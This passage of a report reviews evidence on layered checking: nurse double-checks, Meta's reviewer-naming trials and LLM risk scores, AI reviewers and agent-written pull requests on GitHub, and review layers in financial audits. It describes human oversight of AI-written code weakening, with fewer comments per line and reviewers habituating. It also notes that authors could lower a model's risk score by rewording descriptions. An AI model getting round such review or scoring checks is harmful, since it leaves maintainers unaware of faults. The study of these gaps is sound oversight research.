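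Human checkers often neglect the same parts of the task. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked only 30% of dose calculations and 71% of the rates for intravenous injections. A hospital that introduces scanning and drops the second nurse may therefore leave these steps to one person. It could instead have the second nurse concentrate on them.

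Little evidence compares bar-code scanning with a check by a second nurse. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 4 of 12 errors reached the patient where staff used bar codes, compared with 9 of 10 where two nurses checked and 16 of 23 where one did. These numbers are very small, and the 2019 review rated the study as poor.

There is even less evidence on whether nurses check less carefully after a hospital introduces scanning. Research on automation complacency suggests that they might, especially if the scanner is nearly always right. The Sydney study offers a partial comparison because some wards had replaced paper charts with an electronic medication system. Nurses using that system had 28% lower odds of completing a required second check and 52% lower odds of choosing an optional one.

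Both nurses had to log in to record the check, which took longer than signing a paper chart. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that this put them off, so trust in the computer may not be the reason. Electronic charts also differ from bar-code scanning. In the Swiss survey, nurses who had used scanning believed less strongly in double-checking, but the survey did not test whether they checked less carefully.

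Software can also force a second nurse to sign. Patient Safety Solutions describes a system that locked the computer when a nurse scanned a high-risk medicine and unlocked it only after a colleague confirmed the check. Finding that colleague took 2 to 32 minutes, with an average of 7.5. The lock ensures a second signature, but the colleague has left other patients to give it and so has a reason to sign quickly.

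A 3,200-bed hospital in China reported, based on inspections and nursing records, that two professionals independently checked 100% of high-risk medicines before scanning them. In Sydney, someone looking only at signatures could have concluded that compliance was over 90%, even though only 1% of the required checks were independent.

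## Code review at Meta: a team or a named reviewer

When a programmer asks a whole team to review new code, each member can leave the job to the others. To address this, Meta tested naming one person as the reviewer, with thousands of programmers.

### What a reviewer does

In code review, another programmer reads a proposed change to software before it becomes part of the product. Many companies call such a change a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The programmer who wrote the change describes what it does and how they tested it. The reviewer sees the added and deleted lines highlighted, asks questions, suggests improvements, and accepts or rejects the change. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), one acceptance at Meta is enough to send a diff on to further testing and then to users.

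Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a programmer changes how a calendar app repeats weekly meetings. A test can confirm that a Monday meeting at nine appears again the following Monday, but it won't reveal that the meeting moves by an hour when the clocks change unless somebody thought to test for that. A reviewer who has dealt with clock changes may notice the problem, and can also judge whether the new code is clear enough for others to maintain.

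Programmers at Meta can ask individuals, teams or both to review a change. Much of the company's code is in one shared repository, so they often change parts that another team owns and don't know whom to ask. If they choose the team, any member may do the review. One reader is enough, so team members usually don't duplicate each other's checks. The danger is that nobody starts the review, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

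Earlier evidence of this problem was weak. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) reports that 16% to 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who did not respond, and that the number of non-responders rose with the number of invitations. But that number would rise even if inviting others had no effect on how likely each person was to respond. If each person ignores one invitation in five, inviting five people instead of one raises the expected number of non-responders from 0.2 to 1. Some non-responders may also not have replied because a colleague had already done the review.

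### The 2023 trial

In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues randomly divided 12,500 authors into two equal groups. For one group, whenever an author assigned only a team, the software also assigned one person, drawn at random from the top three reviewers it recommended for that change. The team stayed on the request, so any other member could still do the review. Nothing changed for the other group.

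The recommendations depended mainly on how long each candidate had spent viewing the author's other changes in the past 90 days and on how many reviews the candidate had been assigned. Previous work on the affected files counted for only about 5% of the ranking. The named reviewer was therefore likely to be an active reviewer who knew the author's work, but not necessarily the person who knew the code best.

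Randomising the authors matters because people don't choose between a team and an individual at random. They may choose a team when the code is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar code may take longer to review whoever gets it. A random split balances such differences between the two groups, including those nobody has measured.

The researchers hoped to reduce time in review, which is the hours a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being examined, excluding the hours the author spends reworking it. They also chose the time reviewers spent looking at each change as a guardrail, a measure that the intervention should not make worse. Meta (2022) had adopted the same guardrail in earlier work because a push for speed could encourage people to approve changes without reading them properly.

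Time in review fell by 11.6%. Rigby and colleagues do not give the number of hours, but a change that would have spent ten hours in review would spend about 70 minutes less. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.37). Meta began naming a reviewer on every change that had only a team assigned.

This result makes widespread rubber-stamping unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small drop in reading time, because the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference. Reading time is also an imperfect measure of how carefully people review, as in the circuit-board experiment.

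When Meta announced the new policy, one programmer objected that naming individual reviewers would leave them less time for other reviews. The researchers then looked at code changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant difference in their time in review.

That check doesn't cover the control group's changes, which still had only a team assigned. The same reviewers could receive requests from both groups. Suppose every change would normally take ten hours, but reviewers handle the requests that name them first. Those now take 9.4 hours, and the requests assigned only to a team take 10.6. The trial would show an improvement of about 11%, although the average wait had not changed. If every request named a reviewer, none could gain by moving ahead of team requests. Randomly assigning whole teams, so that each team receives only one kind of request, would show how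 much of the improvement is real.

The gain, if real, could have several explanations. Rigby and colleagues favour the explanation that being named makes a reviewer feel responsible, but a personal request is also harder to overlook. In a separate experiment, Meta sent chat reminders about overdue changes to the reviewers most likely to respond, and the average time in review fell by 7%. The named reviewer could also have been quicker because they knew the author.

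### Firefox: fewer faults with group requests

None of this shows whether named reviewers find more errors. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compared group and individual requests on 66,318 changes to the Firefox web browser, using a measure closer to missed errors. It counted regressions (faults that break something that used to work) that developers later traced to a particular change. About a quarter of the changes caused one.

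The odds of a regression were 30% lower when the author had asked only a group to review the change, after adjustment for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors. At that odds ratio, if 25% of changes sent to individuals caused regressions, about 19% of similar changes sent to groups would. Reviewers also accepted group requests about three and a half hours sooner after adjustment, but the researchers call this difference negligible because it explains almost none of the variation in acceptance time.

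The number of reviewers can't explain the difference, since changes in both groups received an average of 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that group members choose changes they understand and have time for, whereas a developer who names a reviewer may choose the wrong person. On some Firefox teams, a member who volunteers for a review deletes the group request so that nobody else spends time on it, and in effect becomes the named reviewer.

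The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the changes themselves may explain the result. For instance, Firefox advises newcomers to ask their mentors, while staff use group requests more often. Some teams that rarely use group requests may also work on code that breaks more easily. Even so, the finding points to a risk in Meta's remedy. The person the software names may start sooner but know less about the code than the colleague who would eventually have volunteered, and a trial that measures only time would not detect that loss of expertise.

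### Using an AI risk score to direct reviewers

Meta has also tried to send expert reviewers where they are most needed. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious fault in a live service. Meta (2025) built it by training a version of its Llama language model on past changes. The score is the probability the model assigns to the label "risky" rather than "safe" for a new change. The tool can also highlight suspicious lines, but it is separate from the AI reviewers that write comments on code.

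*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of all changes that cause incidents. Flagging 10% at random would catch only 10% on average, the baseline described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025). But most flagged changes may still be harmless. If 10 in 10,000 changes would cause an incident, reviewers would have 1,000 flagged changes containing six of them, and the other four would be among the 9,000 unflagged changes.

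Unflagged changes matter because Meta also uses the score to reduce human review. In 2022 the company said that every change must be reviewed. Its newer system can merge some low-risk changes before a person reviews them or, under further conditions, without human review. By default, only the lowest-scoring 5% of changes written by people are eligible. For changes written by AI systems and other software, the limit is the lowest 20% or 50%, depending on the source. A fault that the model underrates could therefore reach users before any person has looked for it.

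### A named expert for the riskiest changes

Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), studied 15,794 changes over five weeks, all of which the model rated among the riskiest 5%. They randomly assigned about half to the ordinary procedure. For the rest, the software named an additional reviewer, the person it ranked highest for that change.

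A warning appeared if the author tried to merge the change while it was still high-risk and lacked this reviewer's approval. The author could then get approval from this reviewer or another highly recommended one, or add a way to switch the new code off quickly if it failed. The author could also bypass the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, which the system recorded, but few authors did this.

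Programmers complained that the software often named someone who was not the best reviewer for the change. The researchers therefore trained a new recommender to give more weight to substantial comments and recent work with the author and the files. They compared it with the old one over two weeks, this time using the riskiest 2.5% of changes, 5,372 in total. Both groups had a named reviewer and a warning, so only the choice of reviewer differed.

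| Measure | Named reviewer and warning, compared with the ordinary procedure | New recommender, compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Final version below the risk threshold | +9.56% | no significant change |
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.09% | no significant change |
| Comments by all reviewers | +6.18% | no significant change |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% | +6.17% |
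| Time reviewers spent looking | +0.97% | +10.79% |
| Time from publication to merging | +0.45% | no significant change |
| Comments by the recommended reviewer | not compared | +9.94% |
| Acceptances by the recommended reviewer | not compared | +7.77% |

These percentages are relative. If 30% of flagged changes ended up below the threshold under the ordinary procedure, about 33% would do so with a named reviewer and a warning. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the 0.45% as referring to reviewing time, but the period they measure runs from publication to merging and so includes the author's own work.

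The time reviewers spent looking at changes rose by less than 1%, even though the procedure adds a reviewer. If one person had previously read each change and a second now read it for equally long, viewing time would have doubled. The number of commenters rose more, so viewing time per commenter fell by about 4%. Reviewers may have left some of the reading to each other. A simpler explanation is that many of the recommended people would have reviewed the change anyway, so naming them added nobody.

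The drop in risk scores is also hard to interpret, because the same model that flagged the changes scored the revised versions. An author could lower the score by making the code safer, for example by removing a dangerous step. But the model also learned from the titles, summaries and test plans of past changes, so rewriting the description might lower the score without affecting the code. Authors had a reason to seek a lower score, because changes below the threshold didn't need the extra approval. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a model's output and that a lower one may not mean fewer incidents.

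Some of the improvement may therefore have come from authors trying to avoid the named reviewer, not from anything the reviewer found. That could still be useful if it made them more careful. The rise in abandoned changes is also ambiguous, because an author may have dropped a dangerous change or given up on a sound one that had become too much trouble.

The cause of the new recommender's results is clearer, but the results provide little evidence about errors. Better-matched reviewers commented more and accepted more changes, but the total number of comments did not rise significantly, so their comments may partly have replaced those of colleagues. An acceptance, like a nurse's signature, is not evidence of a careful search. The increase in viewing time is more encouraging, but with p = 0.04 and a dozen measures compared, it could easily be due to chance. It also would not have met the stricter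 standard used in the 2023 trial.

### How to test naming alone

Paraspatki and colleagues changed three things at once when they compared their procedure with ordinary review: they named a reviewer, chose someone with relevant experience and warned the author. A trial of naming alone would have the software use the same method to pick a suitable reviewer for every code change. The software would tell reviewers in half the teams that the review was theirs, and send those in the other half an equally prominent message that their team had a review waiting. Any risk warning would appear in both groups or in neither.

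The trial would also have to count faults that reached users, whether or not the named reviewer had commented on the change. Naming one person gives the rest of the team a better reason to stop looking, so the team as a whole could catch fewer faults even if the named reviewer caught more.

Production incidents may be too rare for this purpose. If 1% of flagged changes caused an incident, a trial would need about 35,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. Collecting them at the rate of the five-week trial would take about 22 weeks. Regressions are much more common. If they followed 25% of changes, roughly the rate at Firefox, about 1,100 changes in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 20%. Assigning whole teams to one condition would increase both sample sizes, because changes from the same team tend to resemble one another.

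Such a trial could also record which kinds of fault the named reviewers missed. Naming a reviewer makes clear who should read the change, but not whether that person is responsible for checking its security, its speed or its effect on another team's code. Making that clear would require an owner for each type of error.

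## AI reviewers on GitHub pull requests

Meta's trials were about which person should review a code change. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, an AI reviewer may comment on a change before any person looks at it. Later reviewers can see those comments, so this is a visible sequential check. Sometimes another AI system wrote the code being checked.

### How an AI reviewer enters a pull request

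Each project on GitHub has maintainers, who look after its code and handle the pull requests it receives. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which uses a language model to read proposed changes. It appears in the pull request as one of the reviewers, posts a summary, and comments on particular lines, pointing out possible bugs and security flaws. A pull request may go through several rounds of review by Copilot, people or both, but a human maintainer makes the final decision, as Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) describe in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*

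Many projects also require a minimum number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. Even when a human makes the final decision, an AI review may or may not count towards that minimum. If it does, a project that requires two approvals could merge a change that only one person has read. Otherwise, two people must still approve the change, although both may have read the AI's comments first. A team that wants two human readers therefore needs a rule that requires approval from two people.

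*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses 7,416 comments that 29 reviewer bots left on changes written by AI agents. The researchers compared an AI model's judgements with their own on 200 comments, then used the model to sort the comments and rate their relevance. About 14% concerned bug fixes, 12% testing and 12% documentation. More than half fitted none of the categories and mostly concerned configuration. The average relevance was 6.9 out of 10, and it tended to be lower on pull requests with more bot comments. Those pull requests also tended to take longer to merge, but the correlation was weak (0.19), and a large change might attract more comments and take longer anyway.

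People and AI reviewers tend to comment on different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared their comments on agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the human ones. Missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones. The researchers also gave three AI reviewers 446 changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best AI reviewer raised only 3.9% of those concerns. This is not its overall catch rate, because the scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid problems that people had not mentioned. Instruction files differ from ordinary code, but if the pattern is similar for code, a human reviewer adds most by looking for problems that the AI has not mentioned.

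### Where developers look after an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether developers still look for those problems. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 short programs, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, all but one working professionally at the time. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

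Developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. For example, in a program that converts numbers between formats, three developers working without the AI raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

ChatGPT's reviews found 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews submitted final reviews that covered a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings and searched for the rest as well as developers did alone, they would have found about 71%. Instead, they seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed, though this estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

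The problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. This would explain the whole shortfall only if the correlation between ChatGPT's misses and the developers' were about 0.85, more than twice the average that Kohli found between AI models' errors. Developers therefore probably also searched less thoroughly in places ChatGPT hadn't marked. But the experiment was small, and its regression results are compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer identified a given problem.

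The final reviews contained an average of 11.8 issues when developers started from ChatGPT's review, compared with 7.7 when they didn't. About 7.1 of the 11.8 came from ChatGPT, and the developers added the other 4.7. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6, while the planted problems averaged 2.2. The reviews that started from ChatGPT's identified no more of the planted problems, so counting comments would have given a misleading picture of their quality.

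The automated review did not save time. The median review took 42 minutes with ChatGPT's comments and 37 without them. The median rose to 50 minutes when developers had the complete list of planted problems, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. Developers would then check the code without being influenced by the AI's comments, and they wouldn't lose any time savings, because the automated review hadn't saved time. Newer models find more problems than GPT-4 did, which leaves fewer for developers to find but also gives them more reason to skip looking for problems themselves.

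Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) studied AI-assisted review at the Swedish company WirelessCar in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. In one review, an AI assistant began by summarising the change and pointing out possible problems. In the other, it only answered questions, partly so that its suggestions would not draw attention away from the rest of the code. Developers generally preferred to have the AI go first, especially when a change was large or unfamiliar. The study did not count missed defects, so it can't show whether the version they preferred helped them catch more.

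### More changes and more comments

Outside the laboratory, an AI reviewer can also affect how many changes people submit. Xu and colleagues followed 2,591 maintainers of Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. In that period, 689 began using Copilot to help review pull requests, and the other 1,902 never did. The researchers compared how adopters' monthly activity changed after they started using Copilot with how activity changed among maintainers who had not yet adopted it.

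After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, which would mean about a quarter more comments in total. A maintainer in the sample typically reviewed one or two pull requests a month, so the absolute numbers were small. The comment count may include Copilot's own comments, in which case maintainers had more to read but did not necessarily write more.

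The tool may not have caused the whole increase, because maintainers or their projects chose when to use it, and a project that expected more contributions had a good reason to turn it on. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick feedback encouraged people to contribute. Pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month but later fell below the level in the comparison group. Pull requests from bots kept rising, though most of these bots follow fixed rules and are not AI agents.

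Pull requests submitted by people were merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to be merged if it had a Copilot review. Pull requests submitted by bots were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. An AI reviewer can therefore speed up some changes while the project receives more of them, so the maintainer may have no less work.

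*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help if developers who are already overloaded are the most likely to use them.

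Among those asked how their work had changed, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the design and purpose of a change, and 14% disagreed. In interviews, some developers said they could do this because AI tools cleared up low-level problems first. This division of labour is sensible if the tools catch those problems reliably, but otherwise there may be nobody looking for the ones they miss. Surveyed developers also worried about relying too much on AI reviews.

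### Who has read the change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared 9,616 pull requests written by AI agents with 5,574 written by people in the same projects. The table shows who reviewed them, as a share of all pull requests in each group.

| Reviewed by | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
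| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People reviewed almost the same share of both groups, 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones (the sum of the last two rows). The main difference is that an AI reviewer was involved more often when an agent had written the code. The result also depends on which projects are included. Across all the projects in the data, 61% of agent-written pull requests received no review, compared with 29% in the projects where the researchers could compare the two groups.

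A comment from a person doesn't always mean the person checked the code. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues excluded these instructions and comments about automated tools, then counted the rest as human review, including short messages such as "done" and "thanks".

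Human review of agent-written code seems to have become more common since mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which cover a different set of projects and include unmerged changes.

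The same analysis found that 40.1% of agent-written changes had been examined only by the developer who ran the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether people review agent-written code more or less often than human-written code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

Suppose a project merges 100 changes written by people and 100 written by agents. A colleague reads 80 of the human-written changes. Of the agent-written changes, nobody reads 15, only the developer who ran the agent reads 40, and somebody else reads the other 45. If that developer counts as a reviewer, people reviewed 85% of the agent-written changes, compared with 80% of the human-written ones. If the developer counts as an author, only 45% of the agent-written changes had an independent review.

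Both ways of counting are reasonable. The developer did not write the code line by line and may notice problems that its author would overlook. But the developer also gave the agent its instructions, and if those were wrong, may miss the same mistake in the code. A colleague who starts from what the software is supposed to do is more likely to notice it, like the second nurse who starts from the original prescription. In the experiment with silent defects, the person who ran the agent was the only human checker and fixed 39% of the defects.

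### How closely people read

The share of changes that people review is a poor indicator of how thoroughly they review them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code as a rough measure of attention in more than 2,000 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for changes without them. These figures exclude accounts that automatically submit very large numbers of changes.

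The share of changes reviewed barely fell over the same period. It stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

Much of the fall in comments per line may reflect the growing amount of code. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much as before. If comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30%. This estimate is approximate because it combines a median for contributors with an average across all changes, but it suggests that reviewers may be writing as many comments as before across much more code.

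Workload would also help to explain why the number of comments fell for changes with no sign of AI use. A reviewer with three times as much to read has less time for each change, whoever wrote it. Complacency about AI-written code would explain this only if many of those changes contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. That is quite possible, since they found signs of AI use in only 17% of pull requests and describe this figure as a minimum.

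Comments per line can also fall for harmless reasons. AI-written code may contain long stretches of routine tests that need little discussion. An AI reviewer may already have pointed out a problem, so a person doesn't need to repeat it. A reviewer who concentrates on design may write one important comment instead of five about variable names.

Workload and coverage can rise while comments per line fall. Suppose a maintainer used to receive ten 100-line changes a month. She reviewed five of them and wrote ten comments, or 20 per 1,000 lines reviewed. Now she receives 20 such changes a month, reviews 17 and writes 17 comments, or ten per 1,000 lines. She reviews 85% of the changes instead of 50%, but writes half as many comments per line reviewed.

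### Do reviewers get used to AI-written code?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether individual reviewers became less demanding with experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

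In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agent-written changes rose, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. The agents were also not submitting smaller changes than before.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems approves more changes and comments less, even if she reads just as carefully. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. Approval did rise more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate when each reviewer's experience grows over the same few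 months.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time as well as reading time, so the increase doesn't show that people read more slowly. It may reflect growing queues.

A second paper on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), looked for signs of carelessness in their comments. It found no steady decline in how varied, specific or constructive the wording was. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end. The reviewers commented less often, but their comments were no vaguer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were reviewing carelessly.

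Knowing that AI wrote the code also doesn't seem to make people careless from the outset. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to compare how 32 participants reviewed code with and without a label saying that a language model had written it. Participants spent more time on the labeled code and scrutinized it just as closely. An experiment of this kind would not show whether reviewers become less careful over several months as they get used to AI-written code.

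Agarwal and colleagues contrast the habituation result with their own finding that fewer agent-written changes go unreviewed. Their finding measures whether anybody reviewed a change at all, while the habituation result tracks the decisions of people who are already reviewing. The two also cover different periods, since the habituation data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed changes began to fall. A project could require a person to look at every agent-written change, and so review far more of them, while each reviewer approved a larger share with fewer comments.

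## Financial audits: joint auditors, layers of review and AI tools

Financial audits have stricter rules about who answers for the result than software projects, where it may never become clear which reviewer should have caught a fault. A company's directors prepare its accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to mislead investors. One partner in the firm takes responsibility for that opinion, but other people do most of the checking.

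### From the junior's test to the partner's signature

Junior staff carry out most of the detailed tests. One of them might compare 40 recorded sales with the delivery notes and describe the results in a working paper. A senior or manager reviews the paper, and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, reviews the most important judgements before signing. For listed companies and some others, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team also examines the main judgements. At some companies, a second audit firm does part of the work and also signs the opinion.

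Reviewers usually read the record of a test instead of repeating the test. Suppose a junior auditor checks 40 sales against their delivery notes and cannot find two of the notes, but ticks all 40 sales anyway. The manager who reviews the record will see nothing wrong unless he asks for the delivery notes. If the junior had recorded that two notes were missing but still concluded that all the sales were genuine, the manager could notice that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

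Extra layers of review can add only a limited amount if reviewers rely on the working papers. Suppose juniors catch 80% of misstatements, and half of those they miss leave some trace in the papers. A manager who notices 80% of these traces raises the total to 88%, and more people reading the same papers could not raise it above 90%. Two people who test independently, each catching 80%, would together catch 96%.

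Inspectors find problems that got through every layer of review. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), includes results of inspections by professional bodies. Common problems were gaps in the evidence and too little challenge of managers' assumptions. At smaller firms, the inspectors also found weaknesses in some engagement quality reviews. These findings don't measure how often the layers catch problems, because inspectors also work from the audit file and may miss misstatements that left no trace in it.

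### Working for a reviewer

A junior auditor who expects a review may be less careful, because the manager may catch any mistake, or more careful, because the working paper shows who did the test. Both effects have appeared in other kinds of checking. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors when a colleague would check after them, and in Berlin the promise of individual feedback restored effort.

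For auditors, the balance probably depends on what the reviewer can see. If managers read only the working papers, a careless test with a neat write-up attracts no criticism, so expecting a review may improve the write-up more than the test. A manager could instead repeat five of the 40 comparisons without saying beforehand which ones. If the junior ticked two sales without evidence, the manager has a 24% chance of picking at least one of them. If the junior did this in ten such tests, the manager would have a 93% chance of finding at least one.

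Managers also learn whose work they can trust. If one junior makes mistakes in 2% of tests and another in 10%, an hour spent on the second junior's papers will probably uncover more mistakes, so it makes sense to read the first junior's papers faster. But a manager who reads those papers lightly will find few mistakes in them, which seems to confirm the trust. The second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiment eased off similarly. Repeating a few tests from every junior would show whether the trust was still justified.

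### The free-riding argument against joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms audit the same company and sign the opinion together. Supporters argue that one firm can catch what the other misses, and that two are harder for the company's managers to pressure. If the company replaces the firms at different times, one of them always knows its business already.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, argue that a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can make the evidence less precise, leaving more doubt about the true figures. They attribute this to free-riding, since each firm pays for its own testing but also benefits from what the other finds.

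An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditors would expect to lose €1.6 million in damages and lost business if they did no testing. Every ten days of testing costs €90,000 and halves the remaining expected loss. In the joint audit, the big firm bears 75% of any loss and the small firm 25%. The table shows how much each additional ten days of testing would save.

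| Days of testing | Saving to one firm that bears the whole loss | Saving to the big firm (75%) | Saving to the small firm (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | €800,000 | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| 11–20 | €400,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| 21–30 | €200,000 | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| 31–40 | €100,000 | €75,000 | €25,000 |
| 41–50 | €50,000 | €37,500 | €12,500 |

A firm keeps testing as long as the next ten days would save it more than €90,000. A single firm that bears the whole loss therefore tests for 40 days. In the joint audit, the big firm stops after 30. The small firm would have tested for 20 days on its own, but after the big firm's 30 days, another ten would save it only €25,000, so it does no testing. The joint audit leaves an eighth of the original risk, twice the sixteenth that a single firm would leave. As in Varian's total-effort case, the party with the most to gain does all the work.

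The result depends on how the loss is divided between the firms. If the small firm could not pay its share of the damages and the big firm bore more than 90% of the loss, the big firm would again test for 40 days. Two big firms might each lose their whole reputation, and then signing jointly would not much weaken either firm's incentive to test. The danger is greatest when a big firm can shift part of the loss to a partner that has little reason to test.

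It also matters whether the two firms test the same things. If one audits sales and the other audits stock, neither can leave its own part to the other. But each figure may then get only one test, even though the company pays two firms.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

Joint audits began in France and Denmark in the 1930s to make auditors more competent and independent, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. French law has required them for some companies since 1966. Denmark ended its requirement for listed companies on 1 January 2005, which allowed researchers to compare joint audits with single ones.

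Between 2002 and 2010, Danish listed companies outside the financial sector paid more for joint audits than for single audits, but abnormal accruals did not differ significantly between the two. Accruals are accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow, such as a sale recorded before the customer pays. Researchers call them abnormal when they are larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts, which can mean that managers adjusted profits and the auditors accepted it.

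Accruals at large French companies were also similar to those elsewhere in Europe. French companies looked slightly worse on another measure. They may have been more likely to just beat an earnings benchmark, such as the previous year's profit, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the result to reach it.

These comparisons give little support to the idea that a second audit firm makes accounts more reliable, but they don't establish free-riding either. Abnormal accruals are only a rough measure of how reliable a company's accounts are, and an auditor could miss many errors without affecting them. French companies differ from others in more ways than the number of auditors, and the Danish companies that kept two firms after 2005 chose to. If a second firm caught some errors while both firms tested less, the accounts might look no different. The higher fees may also pay for duplicated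 reading and meetings between the firms more than for additional testing.

Denmark's joint audits may have been especially open to free-riding. H2A, the French audit regulator, reports in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that Danish law had no specific rule on how the two firms should share the work. Without an agreed division, a firm can do less without leaving an obvious gap. The hours each firm spent testing would show free-riding more directly than the audited company's accruals, particularly if pairs of one big and one small firm were compared with pairs of big firms.

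### The lead auditor in a group audit

Many companies have subsidiaries abroad, and local teams (component auditors) test those subsidiaries' accounts, but one firm signs the opinion on the whole group. Under the group audit standard, ISA (UK) 600 in the UK, that firm's team supervises and reviews the component auditors' work. The firm remains responsible for the group opinion even when a component auditor misses an error.

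This rule makes clear who answers for the opinion, but the lead auditor still depends on what the component teams report. Inspections by the professional bodies found weak oversight of component auditors in some audits by smaller firms. Audit firms also make more use of their own remote teams, and the FRC says these teams increasingly make complex judgements that need adequate supervision.

Software gives the lead auditor more to check. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools. The firms generally said that if a component team had used a tool that neither the UK firm nor its global network had approved, the group team would have to review how the component firm had tested it. One firm's policy covered this case explicitly.

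### AI tools that score a whole ledger

Auditors have traditionally tested samples of transactions. Machine-learning tools can instead score every journal entry or sale in a company's ledger and flag the unusual ones, such as a large sale entered late on the last day of the year.

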